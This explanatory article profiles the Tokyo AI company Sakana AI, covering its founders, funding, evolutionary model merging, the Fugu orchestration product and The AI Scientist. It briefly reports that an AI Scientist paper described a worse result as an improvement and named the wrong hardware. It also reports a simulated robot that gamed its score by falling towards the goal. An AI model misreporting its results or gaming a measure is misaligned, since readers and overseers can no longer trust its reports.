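# Sakana AI: its founding, research and role in Japanese AI

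## The founders, their idea and the company's funding

Sakana AI is an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in July 2023. It does research, sells AI products and builds systems for Japanese banks, manufacturers and public bodies. It first drew attention with a method for breeding new AI models from existing ones, and then with The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes the papers. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and the company's logo shows a school of fish with one red fish swimming away. When it announced its first funding, Sakana AI said that the school represents simple parts forming a coherent whole, and the red fish its wish to do something different from everyone else.

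A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks; the models behind ChatGPT are examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models.

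Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of making a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of raw data, usually by predicting what comes next. Post-training adapts a finished model to a language, a task or a set of values, typically at a small fraction of the cost. In evolutionary search, a program makes variants of a candidate solution, scores them, keeps the best and makes new variants from those, for as many rounds as the user's computing resources allow. The candidates can be anything a computer can score, such as the body of a simulated robot, a piece of code or a recipe for blending two models.

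### The founders

Ha, a Canadian born in Hong Kong, came to AI from finance. According to *Sakana AI* (Brown, 2026), a profile written for investors, he spent eight years at Goldman Sachs in Japan, where he traded interest-rate products and became a managing director, and in his spare time he posted AI experiments on an anonymous blog as "hardmaru". In 2016 he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, and later led its research team in Tokyo.

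"World Models" (2018) is the work from those years most relevant to the company. Ha wrote it with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 1997 paper on LSTM, a type of neural network for learning from long sequences. Ha described how the work came about at a company symposium in October 2026 (edited transcript in Sakana AI, 2026). He had been trying to make a program drive a simulated racing car using only the pixels on the screen, and he gave it a model of its world. This model was a network that compressed the screen images into a compact code and predicted what would happen next, while a separate controller chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a controller could learn inside the model's predictions, which Ha calls its "dream". The separation of model and controller came from Schmidhuber's earlier papers, which go back to 1990.

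Schmidhuber joined Sakana AI as Chief Scientific Advisor in September 2026. He works with its laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve the methods or code used to build better AI systems. Ha said at the symposium that the company now plans to have a language model and a world model work together and to keep improving them through automated research, and that this plan differs little from the arrangement in Schmidhuber's papers.

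Jones grew up in a Welsh village and studied computer science at Birmingham. He and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design used in nearly all of today's large language models. A Transformer processes a whole stretch of text at once and calculates how relevant each part is to the others. Jones and Ha met at Google's Tokyo office, where they sat near each other.

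Ito is the founder without a research career. According to Brown, he took a law degree at the University of Tokyo and served as a Japanese diplomat for 15 years before running global business operations at Mercari, an online marketplace for second-hand goods. Sakana AI's website also lists an executive post at Stability AI, the firm known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. His background matters because the company's customers include ministries and banks.

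### The founding argument

In 2025 Ha told AFP that in AI "everyone's kind of doing the same thing": collecting the world's data and building a gigantic model that consumes a great deal of energy (The Star, *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*, 2025). The founders argue that building ever larger models is only one route to better AI. They say nature produced intelligence another way, through evolution and the cooperation of many simple creatures, while food and energy were scarce. They conclude that a company with little computing power can compete if its ideas are good.

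The safest of the founders' claims is that other routes to intelligence exist, since the brain is one. When Sakana AI (2026) announced its Frontier Intelligence Group on 18 September 2026, it said that animals, unlike current models, learn continuously, generalise from far less data and explore out of curiosity. Current models also state falsehoods with confidence and falter in really new situations. None of this shows how to build an alternative or how long it would take.

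When Jones left Google, he held a stronger view, that the Transformer might be reaching diminishing returns. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, the lead investor in the first round, likewise complained that everyone was chasing "yesterday's transformer architectures". Progress since then has weakened that claim, because larger and better-trained Transformers have kept improving and have even contributed to research mathematics. In September 2026 the company took a milder position, calling current systems extraordinary and leaving open whether scale could turn them into artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a person. Even if it could, the company argued, people would want systems that learn as efficiently as the brain, in both data and energy.

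Schmidhuber compared the computing needed by a standard Transformer with that needed by the linear variant he published in 1991. A standard Transformer's computing grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 1,000 times longer takes a million times as much. The linear variant's computing grows in proportion to the length, so the same text takes 1,000 times as much. The saving is useful only if the linear variant performs about as well, which this comparison doesn't measure.

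Jones attributes the scarcity of known alternatives to researchers' incentives. In a 2025 TED talk, according to the company's summary, he argued that the strength of the current approach has stifled the freedom that allowed researchers to invent it. The standard components work so well that small adjustments keep improving results. Researchers who worry that a rival will publish first have good reason to stick to such adjustments, and anyone who tries a new design must expect it to score worse for a while.

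The company's precedent is the neural network, which existed by the 1970s but overtook its competitors across many fields only in the mid-2010s, thanks to people who had worked on it against prevailing opinion. This is a fair argument for patience, but the same history can also be used to argue for scale, because the ideas had to wait for the hardware. Schmidhuber told the symposium that techniques he published in 1991 now run on everyone's phone because computing has become about ten million times cheaper.

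The Frontier Intelligence Group is an attempt to protect that kind of patience inside a company. Its members hold regular meetings, invite outsiders with unorthodox views of intelligence, and get time for speculative work without pressure to raise benchmark scores. One of its maxims is that people should work only on research that would not happen without them. The projects it shows are varied:

- The Continuous Thought Machine gives each artificial neuron a small model of its own and represents information through the timing with which groups of neurons fall into step.
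- A new form of predictive coding trains networks of up to 1,000 layers using only local adjustments. The usual method, backpropagation, sends error signals back through the whole network, which real brains cannot do.
- Work with the chip maker NVIDIA makes Transformers faster and less power-hungry by skipping neurons that a given calculation does not need.

The NVIDIA work has the most immediate use. It improves the Transformer rather than replacing it, with measured gains in speed, memory and energy on models with billions of parameters. Training a network 1,000 layers deep shows that the new rule works in very deep networks, but not whether networks trained this way will be more capable, or cheaper for the same capability.

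The evidence for the claim about scarcity is thinner. When Sakana AI announced a later funding round, it wrote that intelligent life arose from a lack of resources, but conceded in the same passage that it is "debatable" whether intelligence requires such constraints. Ha's favourite illustration is his own experiment with a simulated two-legged robot. When he made the program keep the robot's body small and its energy use low, it produced a small machine that walked like an insect. Without any constraints, it produced a giant with no brain that reached the goal by falling over towards it.

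Ha concludes that an AI needs constraints to have a brain. The facts fit a narrower reading equally well, in which the giant robot raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement, without doing the intended task better, and the size limit prevented this. Limits can push a search towards better solutions, but that does not mean researchers with fewer computers will find better ones.

The appeal to evolution also has a problem. Each animal lived with scarce resources, but evolution as a whole used enormous ones, running for billions of years over vast numbers of organisms, nearly all of which left no surviving descendants. Evolutionary search on a computer also uses a lot of resources, because every variant must be scored. It needs little computation when scoring is quick and the search starts from material that is already good.

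Sakana AI says it chose to combine other people's existing models instead of "reinventing the wheel" by training another large one. There is also an economic argument for this choice. Ha likes to say that foundation models lose their value faster than almost any other financial asset in history, and a young company might sensibly let others bear that loss. Brown cites an estimate that the computing for a single training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 cost over $500 million, which is more than Sakana AI had raised in total by April 2026.

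The obvious objection is that a method that needs finished models cannot show that AI can be developed without the spending that produced them. 王 (2026), in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, uses this objection to question the company's reputation as Japan's AI champion, since a recent version of Namazu, its language model for Japanese users, is adapted from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Brown, earlier versions were based on models from DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. This is not improper, because developers who publish weights expect others to build on them. The objection does limit the conclusion, however. Good ideas may let a small company add a great deal to existing models at low cost, but only as long as others keep paying for pre-training and releasing the results.

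Ha has since changed the plan to address that weakness. At the October symposium he said an independent Japanese AI would rest on pre-training, post-training and orchestration, in which one model assigns work to others, as the company's product Fugu does. Sakana AI has now begun to pre-train its own series of models. This is a considerable change for a company founded on the view that it need not join the race, and it makes access to funding more important than before.

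### Funding and the listing reports

On 16 January 2024, Sakana AI announced a seed round of $30 million (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Lux Capital led the round, joined by Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, and three large Japanese groups, NTT, KDDI and Sony. Lux Capital's *Our Investment in Japan’s Sakana AI 魚* also names individual investors, including Jeff Dean, who leads AI work at Google.

Sakana AI raised its Series A in two steps during 2024. VentureBeat reported the first as $100 million, led by New Enterprise Associates, Khosla and Lux, with NVIDIA taking part. By 17 September, Japanese banks and industrial companies had roughly doubled the total. Sakana AI's *Announcing Our Series A* (2024) gives it as "approximately $200M", and Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Valued at $1.5 Billion in Funding Round* (2024) as about ¥30 billion, or $214 million. Japan's three largest banking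 groups all invested, and MUFG (2024), the parent of the country's biggest bank, announced that it had become the largest Japanese corporate shareholder. The company, which had 20 staff, was valued at $1.5 billion, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. JST's *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview with Ito, notes that Sakana AI became a "unicorn", a private company worth over $1 billion, faster than any other company in Japan.

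The size of the Series B is harder to establish because the company kept adding to it. eWEEK's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan’s Most Valuable Unicorn* (2025) reported $135 million in November 2025 at a valuation of ¥400 billion, about $2.6 billion. The company database Sacra's *Sakana AI* gives the sum as ¥20 billion. MUFG, Khosla and Lux invested again, and new investors included the investment arm of the Australian bank Macquarie and In-Q-Tel, a venture firm with links to the CIA.

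Google invested in January 2026. Sakana AI did not disclose the amount, but said that in exchange it would build products on Google's Gemini and Gemma models, report back on their quality, and use Google's platform to serve banks and government bodies. Brown thinks Google sees the company mainly as a way to sell its own models in Japan. Citigroup invested in February and Mitsubishi Electric in March.

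On 9 April 2026 the company reported that its Series B had reached ¥32 billion ($200 million), so about ¥12 billion of it must have arrived after November. The round valued the company at ¥432 billion ($2.7 billion), including the new money, and brought the total raised since its founding to ¥66 billion ($412 million).

Nikkei Asia has reported that Sakana AI raised ¥31 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. This is most likely roughly the whole ¥32 billion Series B, counted in the half-year in which it closed. Additional money would be difficult to reconcile with the company's announced total, because the seed round of less than ¥5 billion, the ¥30 billion Series A and the Series B already make up that amount. The company also still lists the Series B as its latest round.

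Nikkei Asia was the first to report that Sakana AI had appointed Goldman Sachs, Ha's former employer, to advise on a stock-market listing in autumn 2027 at the earliest, and would spend the proceeds on model development, hiring and sales. 杨 (2026) relayed the report on 9 November 2026 in *消息称 Sakana AI 最早 2027 秋 IPO*. The next day, Jiji Press's *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026) cited informed sources who said that preparations had begun and that the company was considering both Japanese and American exchanges. According to 王, Nikkei Asia expected that the listing might value the company above Mercari, whose market value was about ¥680 billion, more than one and a half times Sakana AI's valuation in April.

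The company replied on X that it had no plans to go public in the near term and that its priority was still to build Japan's national AI champion. This does not rule out a listing a year away.

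## Building new models by merging and combining existing ones

In March 2024, eight months after its founding, Sakana AI published research on model merging that first tested the founders' argument about doing more with less. Model merging means building a new model from the weights or layers of existing ones, with little or no further training. Hobbyists were already doing this with free software, and their merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. These hobbyists chose which models to combine, and in what proportions, largely by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary search to choose the proportions.

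### How the search works

If two developers post-train separate copies of the same base model for different jobs, each weight in one copy, A, has a counterpart in the other, B. When a weight is 1.4 in A and 0.8 in B, merging them in equal shares of 0.5 gives 1.1, while shares of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B give 1.34. Nobody can tell from these numbers which merge is better, so a program builds both merged models, tests them on the same task and keeps the one that scores higher. A real model has billions of weights, but one pair of shares can apply to all of them, so the search has very few numbers to adjust.

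Akiba and colleagues worked with each model's change from the base model, here +0.4 for A and −0.2 for B. The program multiplies each change by its share and adds the results to the base weight, which again gives 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.34. With this method, the shares don't have to add up to 1.

Changes in opposite directions partly cancel each other, and the team used two existing techniques to reduce this. TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes, then for each weight averages only the increases or only the decreases, whichever are larger in total. In the example, it would keep A's +0.4 and ignore B's −0.2. DARE deletes a random portion of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half, a remaining change of 0.4 becomes 0.8. The portion kept is called the density.

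The method allows a separate share and density for each layer, one of the processing stages stacked inside a Transformer. Finer settings brought no notable improvement with the data available, so the reported model uses one share and one density for each of its three source models, giving six numbers to optimize.

The team used CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. All six numbers start at 0.5, and the algorithm draws random variations around that point, nine per round by the paper's formula. For each variation, the program builds the merged model, tests it on 1,069 mathematics questions and records the share it gets right. The algorithm then moves the centre of its next draw towards the best variations and adjusts how widely, and in which directions, the new ones will vary. After 1,000 variations, the team kept the one with the highest score.

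Akiba and colleagues call mixing weights in this way a search in parameter space. A search in data flow space leaves the weights unchanged and changes the route that data takes through the layers. Data may pass from a layer of model A to a layer of model B and later return. With two 32-layer models, each step can use any of 64 layers or be skipped, so a 60-step route can take 65<sup>60</sup> forms, a number with 109 digits. To make the problem manageable, the researchers lined up three copies of the full set of layers, each in the original order, and let the search switch each of the 192 positions on or off.

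A layer tends to work badly on data unlike what it received in training, so the search also evolved a scaling factor for each jump between layers. When the team removed these factors from a finished model, its performance fell by more than 20 percent. The two kinds of search can be combined by using a model made by mixing weights as one of the source models in a search for routes through layers.

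Merging differs from fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, and from distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. A merging program scores finished candidates but doesn't use their errors to correct the weights, as training does. People can also run several models side by side and combine their answers, but then they pay to run all of them. Mixing the weights of three models produces a single model that is the same size as each of them and costs no more to run. A model built from a new route through existing models' layers is usually larger, because it contains more layers.

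### The Japanese mathematics experiment

Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They merged Shisa Gamma, a Japanese language model, with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. Other developers had made all three from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights. The test consisted of 250 school-level word problems in Japanese, and an answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The team also measured general ability in Japanese with a standard set of nine tasks, including the same kind of mathematics test run under different conditions.

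| Model | Weights (billions) | Japanese mathematics (% correct) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 7 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged: weights | 7 | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged: route | 10 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Merged: weights, then route | 10 | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 | 70 | 18.0 | 64.5 |
| Swallow (Japanese) | 70 | 13.6 | 71.5 |
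| GPT-3.5 | not public | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | not public | 78.8 | – |

Mixing weights accounts for nearly all of the gain. The best source model solved 75 of the 250 problems, the weight merge 130 and the combined version 138. The combined version's lead of eight over the weight merge could easily be chance, as could the weight merge's lead of four over GPT-3.5, but the weight merge's lead of 55 over the best source model could not. On general Japanese, the paper slightly overstates its results. It says both the weight merge and the combined version beat the previous best Japanese model with 70 billion weights, Japanese StableLM, which scored 68.3. Only the weight merge did, and Swallow scored higher than the weight merge.

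The rule that answers must be in Japanese explains part of the jump. WizardMath gets 83.2 percent on the English test these problems come from, so it could already do the mathematics and mostly lacked the Japanese. In a later run with 13-billion-weight models, Akiba and colleagues found problems that the mathematics model had reasoned through correctly in English and that the merged model answered in Japanese. In other cases, the merged model avoided errors in understanding or reasoning. Akiba and colleagues call success on problems that no source model had solved "emergent capabilities", which seems generous. Still, combining skills from two separate models is useful, and it took no gradient-based training.

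The search also made a large difference. When the team merged the same three models with settings from a popular guide, TIES-Merging scored 4.4 percent alone and 35.2 percent combined with DARE. Fine-tuning the source models on the 1,069 questions used in the search reached 43.2 percent at best, and that model got worse at general Japanese. This is a fair comparison for someone who has only those questions, but it doesn't show that merging beats fine-tuning with plenty of data. The team could not retrain a model on all the source models' training data because the developers of those models had not published it.

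The method also worked on other models. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the better source model scored 13.2 percent and the best merged model scored 34.0 percent. The team also merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of a model that answers questions about images. On 50 questions about pictures of Japanese life, merging raised the score for overlap with reference answers from 41.1 to 51.2. Others later used the method on image generators.

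### What limits merging

Mixing weights works only for models with the same architecture, and in practice only for those descended from the same base model, because otherwise a weight in one model has no meaningful counterpart in the other. Changing the route that data takes through the layers can in principle combine models with different architectures. But the scaling factors failed when one model had been fine-tuned for much longer than the other, and the experiments with 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models both used closely related models.

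A person also has to choose the source models. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models, including a German one and a biomedical one, the score fell from 50.0 to 40.8 percent, so the search only partly compensated for poor choices. Merged models also inherit their sources' faults, and some gave answers that lacked logical coherence.

Most of the computation goes into scoring. Testing a thousand candidates on 1,069 questions each means generating more than a million answers. This takes little computation compared with pre-training, but the amount grows with the size of the models and the length of the answers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict which recipe to try next, gives competitive results with far fewer trials. According to the survey, it works particularly well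 when the search only has to set mixing proportions. That is close to the six-number search that produced most of the gain in the Japanese experiment. Automatic search was clearly valuable there, but an evolutionary method may not have been necessary.

Any search that tries a thousand candidates and keeps the best will favour some that scored well by luck. Akiba and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the 250 test problems out of the search. They also avoided the standard training questions, which the mathematics models had already seen. Two weaknesses remain. The search and test questions came from the same collection, so the result shows success only on new problems of a familiar kind. For the route merges, the team also tried the source models in every order and reported the best scores. The risk of rewarding luck is greater when people merge models to climb a public leaderboard.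 Akiba and colleagues predicted that Automerger, which randomly combined models from the top 20, would end up fitted too closely to the leaderboard's tests.

### From merging to orchestration

Merging requires access to models' weights, even with a better search method, and the developers of the strongest models keep those models' weights private. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine models by their behaviour instead. Orchestration, in which one model directs others, requires only the access that any customer can buy.

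The company's researchers developed two versions of the idea in papers for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In Trinity, a small coordinator, made by evolutionary search, calls on several models over several turns and assigns each one to think, do the work or check it. The Conductor is a language model that writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the model that should carry it out and a list of the earlier results that model may see.

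Fugu, which went on general sale in June 2026, turned both into products. The standard version builds on Trinity but drops the roles. It calculates a score for each available model based on the request, then passes the request to the model it selects. Because Fugu writes no text of its own at this stage, the choice adds little delay. It can choose again at every turn of a long task.

Sakana AI trained Fugu in two stages. In the first, every available model attempted a large set of questions several times, and Fugu learned to choose among the models according to how often each succeeded. Suppose three models solve a question 90, 80 and 20 percent of the time. With one possible setting of the company's formula (a "temperature" of 0.1), Fugu should learn to choose them about 73, 27 and less than 0.1 percent of the time, so a model that is nearly as good as the best still gets used. In the second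 stage, the company used a relative of CMA-ES to adjust Fugu on complete programming tasks, scored only on whether the task was completed. This helped because some models that plan well are unreliable at editing files or using tools. Evolutionary search was practical because only a small set of numbers inside Fugu could change.

Fugu Ultra follows the Conductor and can write plans of up to five steps. During training, a plan that the system could not read earned 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer earned 0.5, and one that led to the right answer earned 1. Models working on the same plan can see each other's work only where the plan allows it. The company says that without this limit, later models tend to follow the first one's approach.

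One example from the technical report shows how this can help. Fugu Ultra was asked to set up a server for software packages and gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which built the server and ran a check that appeared to show it was reachable. Fugu Ultra then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for risks. Opus found that the check had reached a stray server left running earlier, and GPT-5.5 used Opus's findings to finish the job.

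### Did Fugu match the strongest American models?

Sakana AI said in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, that Fugu Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic model was publicly available at the time, so Fugu could not use them. The Decoder, a technology news site, thought Fugu would probably have scored even higher with them.

The company's figures support the narrower claim that orchestration can beat the models it uses. The technical report compares Fugu Ultra with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11 benchmarks. Fugu Ultra beat all three on seven, tied for the top score on one and lost to at least one of them on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 73.7 against 69.2 for Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, its lead was only 50.0 to 49.8. The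 standard Fugu scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, about ten points lower than Opus 4.8 alone.

Fugu's results against Fable 5 are mixed. Sakana AI reports that both versions of Fugu beat Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists wins on several coding tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the blog Build Fast with AI puts Fable 5 at 80.3 percent, nearly seven points ahead of Fugu Ultra. "Shoulder-to-shoulder" is a reasonable description of the results overall, but not of those on SWE-Bench Pro.

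All of these comparisons share a weakness, which is that Sakana AI measured Fugu itself but took its rivals' scores from their developers wherever it could. The software around a model, which lets it edit files and run programs, can change its score considerably. Build Fast with AI argued that differences in this software could explain part of the 4.5-point lead over Opus, and noted that nobody had yet independently confirmed the results.

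The demonstrations in which every system worked under the same conditions are more informative, and their results do not uniformly support the company's statement that Fugu models "consistently outperform" the others. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774 and the best rival with 0.9781, a gap smaller than the variation between Fugu Ultra's own three runs. Another task was to write a program that finds the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Fugu Ultra scored 0.776 out of 1, against 0.642 for the best single model, but the standard Fugu scored only 0.473.

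Little evidence comes from outside the company. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, described one user's test, which asked Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 to build the same video game. Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. Both games had faults. This was a single attempt, and Fugu Ultra's reported cost is hard to reconcile with the 89,000 tokens (pieces of text) it reportedly used, which would cost about $4 even at its highest list price.

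### The claim about export controls

In the launch announcement, Sakana AI also promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The United States had just restricted access to Fable and Mythos, and Sakana AI argued that no country or company should depend on a single supplier. The company said Fugu would route around any provider that cut off access.

That offers real protection against losing one supplier, but much less against the risk named in the promise, because the three leading models the company identified in Fugu's pool all came from American companies. A US rule covering all three would have removed them together. Losing even one could hurt performance, since Fugu relied mostly on GPT-5.5 for one programming benchmark and on Gemini for graduate-level science. The technical report's main score table doesn't include results with a provider removed, which would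 have been the natural test of the claim.

The July update shows the same dependence. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points and wins over Fable 5 in complex coding and reasoning. Sakana AI attributed the improvement to orchestrating the latest frontier models, so Fugu Ultra had gained from other companies' progress.

The company has since moved towards open-weight models, which are harder to take away because users can keep a copy. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (11 September 2026) presented Fugu Max, a cheaper version that draws on many open-weight and specialised models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron family. It said the new Fugu Ultra worked "without the indispensable reliance on the frontier models it orchestrates". This wording implies that Fugu Ultra still uses frontier models but could work without any particular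 one.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, the current product page, goes further and says that Fugu Ultra "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models". It reports the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of them the company's own. Customers cannot easily check the claim of independence because Sakana AI does not disclose which models handle a request. They can exclude particular models from the standard Fugu but not from Fugu Ultra or Fugu Max. Sakana AI does not offer Fugu in the European Union while it works to comply with the bloc's data-protection law and other rules.

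## The AI Scientist and the dispute over its claims

Like Fugu, The AI Scientist runs on other companies' models, but it uses them to carry out a whole machine-learning project and write the paper. Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia (UBC), including Jeff Clune of UBC, and released it in August 2024. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *The AI Scientist* as the first comprehensive framework for "fully automatic scientific discovery".

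### One run of the 2024 version

A person first supplies a template, a short working program that trains a small model, for example on the works of Shakespeare. The person also supplies code for drawing graphs, a blank conference paper and one or two sample ideas. A language model then proposes more ideas, plans experiments for each and scores each for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops ideas that look too similar to published work.

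For each remaining idea, a programming assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the experiment. If the program crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes, revises the plan and starts the next one, for up to five rounds. It then draws the graphs and writes the paper section by section, searching for works to cite in up to 20 rounds. Finally, an automated reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the text and scores it by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

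Lu and colleagues examined one of the papers in detail. It proposed splitting the network in a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, into one branch for overall shape and another for local detail. On a set of points arranged like a dinosaur, the error fell from 0.989 to 0.862, and the figures matched the logs. On another set, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper described as a 3.3 percent improvement. The paper also named the wrong computer chips, and because of a coding mistake, the "local" branch never received the enlarged input it was supposed to use. The method did improve results, but Lu and colleagues doubted the paper's explanation. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea without fully understanding why it works.

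The advertised cost was less than $15 per paper. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers, a run on diffusion models turned 51 ideas into 38 papers for about $250, or less than $7 each. A run on language modelling cost the same but produced only 20 papers.

Lu and colleagues also wrote that the system could produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by their automated reviewer. The evidence was thin. Their 12 runs, with four models on three topics, produced 290 papers. Human reviewers give accepted NeurIPS papers an average score of about 6, and only one run produced a paper that the automated reviewer gave a 6.

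### The 2025 version

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) no longer uses the template. It starts from a broad topic, searches the literature while forming ideas, and writes its experimental code from scratch.

The older version ran experiments one after another, each building on the last, so a poor early choice affected everything after it. The new version builds a tree of experiments. A language model writes several programs to test an idea, and the system runs them at the same time. It marks a program as faulty if the program crashes or if a model that can interpret images finds its graphs unclear or misleading. The system then adds branches by trying to repair some faulty programs and to improve the working ones that a language model judges most promising.

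This search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing one component at a time to find out which ones matter. The best program from each stage becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random starting values so the paper can report an average and a spread.

This searching raises the cost. Clune put the cost of the system's best-known paper at about $140, and the work took 15 hours, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*.

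### The workshop trial

That paper came out of a trial at the ICLR conference in 2025. The team submitted three papers to a workshop there called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative results and studies of deep learning's practical limits. The workshop received 43 submissions. Its organisers told reviewers that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them decline to review such work.

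People made several choices before the papers reached the reviewers. The system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, then about 20 more after the team changed the instructions to favour practical applications. The team picked three, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results or text.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's usual threshold and placed it in about the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two fell short. The team had agreed beforehand with the organisers and the conference's leadership to withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the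 organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, a final check in which they could still have rejected the paper. The Vector Institute in Toronto, where Clune is a faculty member, reports in *The AI Scientist* (2026) that the organisers confirmed they would probably have accepted it.

Workshops also accept preliminary work and are easier to get into than main conferences. Sakana AI puts acceptance rates at 60–70 percent for workshops of this kind and 20–30 percent for the main conferences. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three accepted at the workshop rate. The team reviewed all three papers by main-conference standards and found none good enough.

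The accepted paper tested whether neural networks would get better at combining familiar elements in new ways if training penalised large jumps between their representations of successive symbols. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes worsened it. The reviewers valued the paper's clear account of this failure.

When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which makes the results much less reliable. They also warned that readers could misunderstand which part of the network the penalty applied to. One of the two published reviews contains this mistake, while the other reviewer, who gave the paper a 6, admitted to probably not understanding central parts of it. The trial showed that the system could write a paper that satisfied workshop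 reviewers, who judged its text but not its code.

### What the Nature paper added

In March 2026 *Nature* published "Towards end-to-end automation of AI research", which described both versions and the workshop trial. The main addition was a better automated reviewer, which combines five separate AI reviews into one decision. It let the team study many more papers than people would have had time to read.

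The team compared the automated reviewer's decisions with thousands made by people at ICLR. The reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 66 percent for human reviewers in a similar study at NeurIPS. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing gives 50 percent. Sakana AI also reports that the reviewer matched human judgments on papers published after its model was trained, which answers an earlier concern that the decisions might have been in the model's training data.

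Using this reviewer, the team found that papers scored higher when the system used newer models or had more computing power for its experiments. Sakana AI calls the effect of newer models a "scaling law" and expects much better papers as models advance. Further improvement is plausible, but the scores only measure how well a paper would do in review. Matching human reviewers is also a modest standard, since they often disagree with one another, and a reviewer who reads only the paper is unlikely to notice a fault like the overlapping data.

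### Automated, new, correct and worth knowing

The evidence for fully automated discovery varies widely between the parts of the claim and is strongest for automation. Within a single run, the 2025 version did everything from forming the hypothesis to formatting the references. *Nature*'s readers could also check how it worked, because Sakana AI had published the code of both versions. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of the hidden pitfalls of automated research systems, compares seven systems and credits only the 2024 AI Scientist with covering all four stages from hypothesis to peer review.

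In an independent test, the 2024 version nevertheless needed considerable help. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart had a third-year computer science student set it up to study how recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, could use less energy. The student spent about five hours on installation and 15 on the template, and the team spent another ten on sample ideas and checking the output. Excluding installation, each finished paper took about three and a half hours of human work. GPT-4o cost $42 for seven papers, so the company's figure of $15 per paper was realistic.

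The system tried 12 ideas in this test, ten of its own and two from the team. Five failed because of coding errors that it could not fix. Even when the code ran, it sometimes tested the wrong thing. One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout.

In the 2025 version, the only remaining human contribution was selecting which of the system's papers to submit. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI wrote the paper, but it doesn't establish how many attempts failed for each success, or therefore how much an acceptable paper costs to produce.

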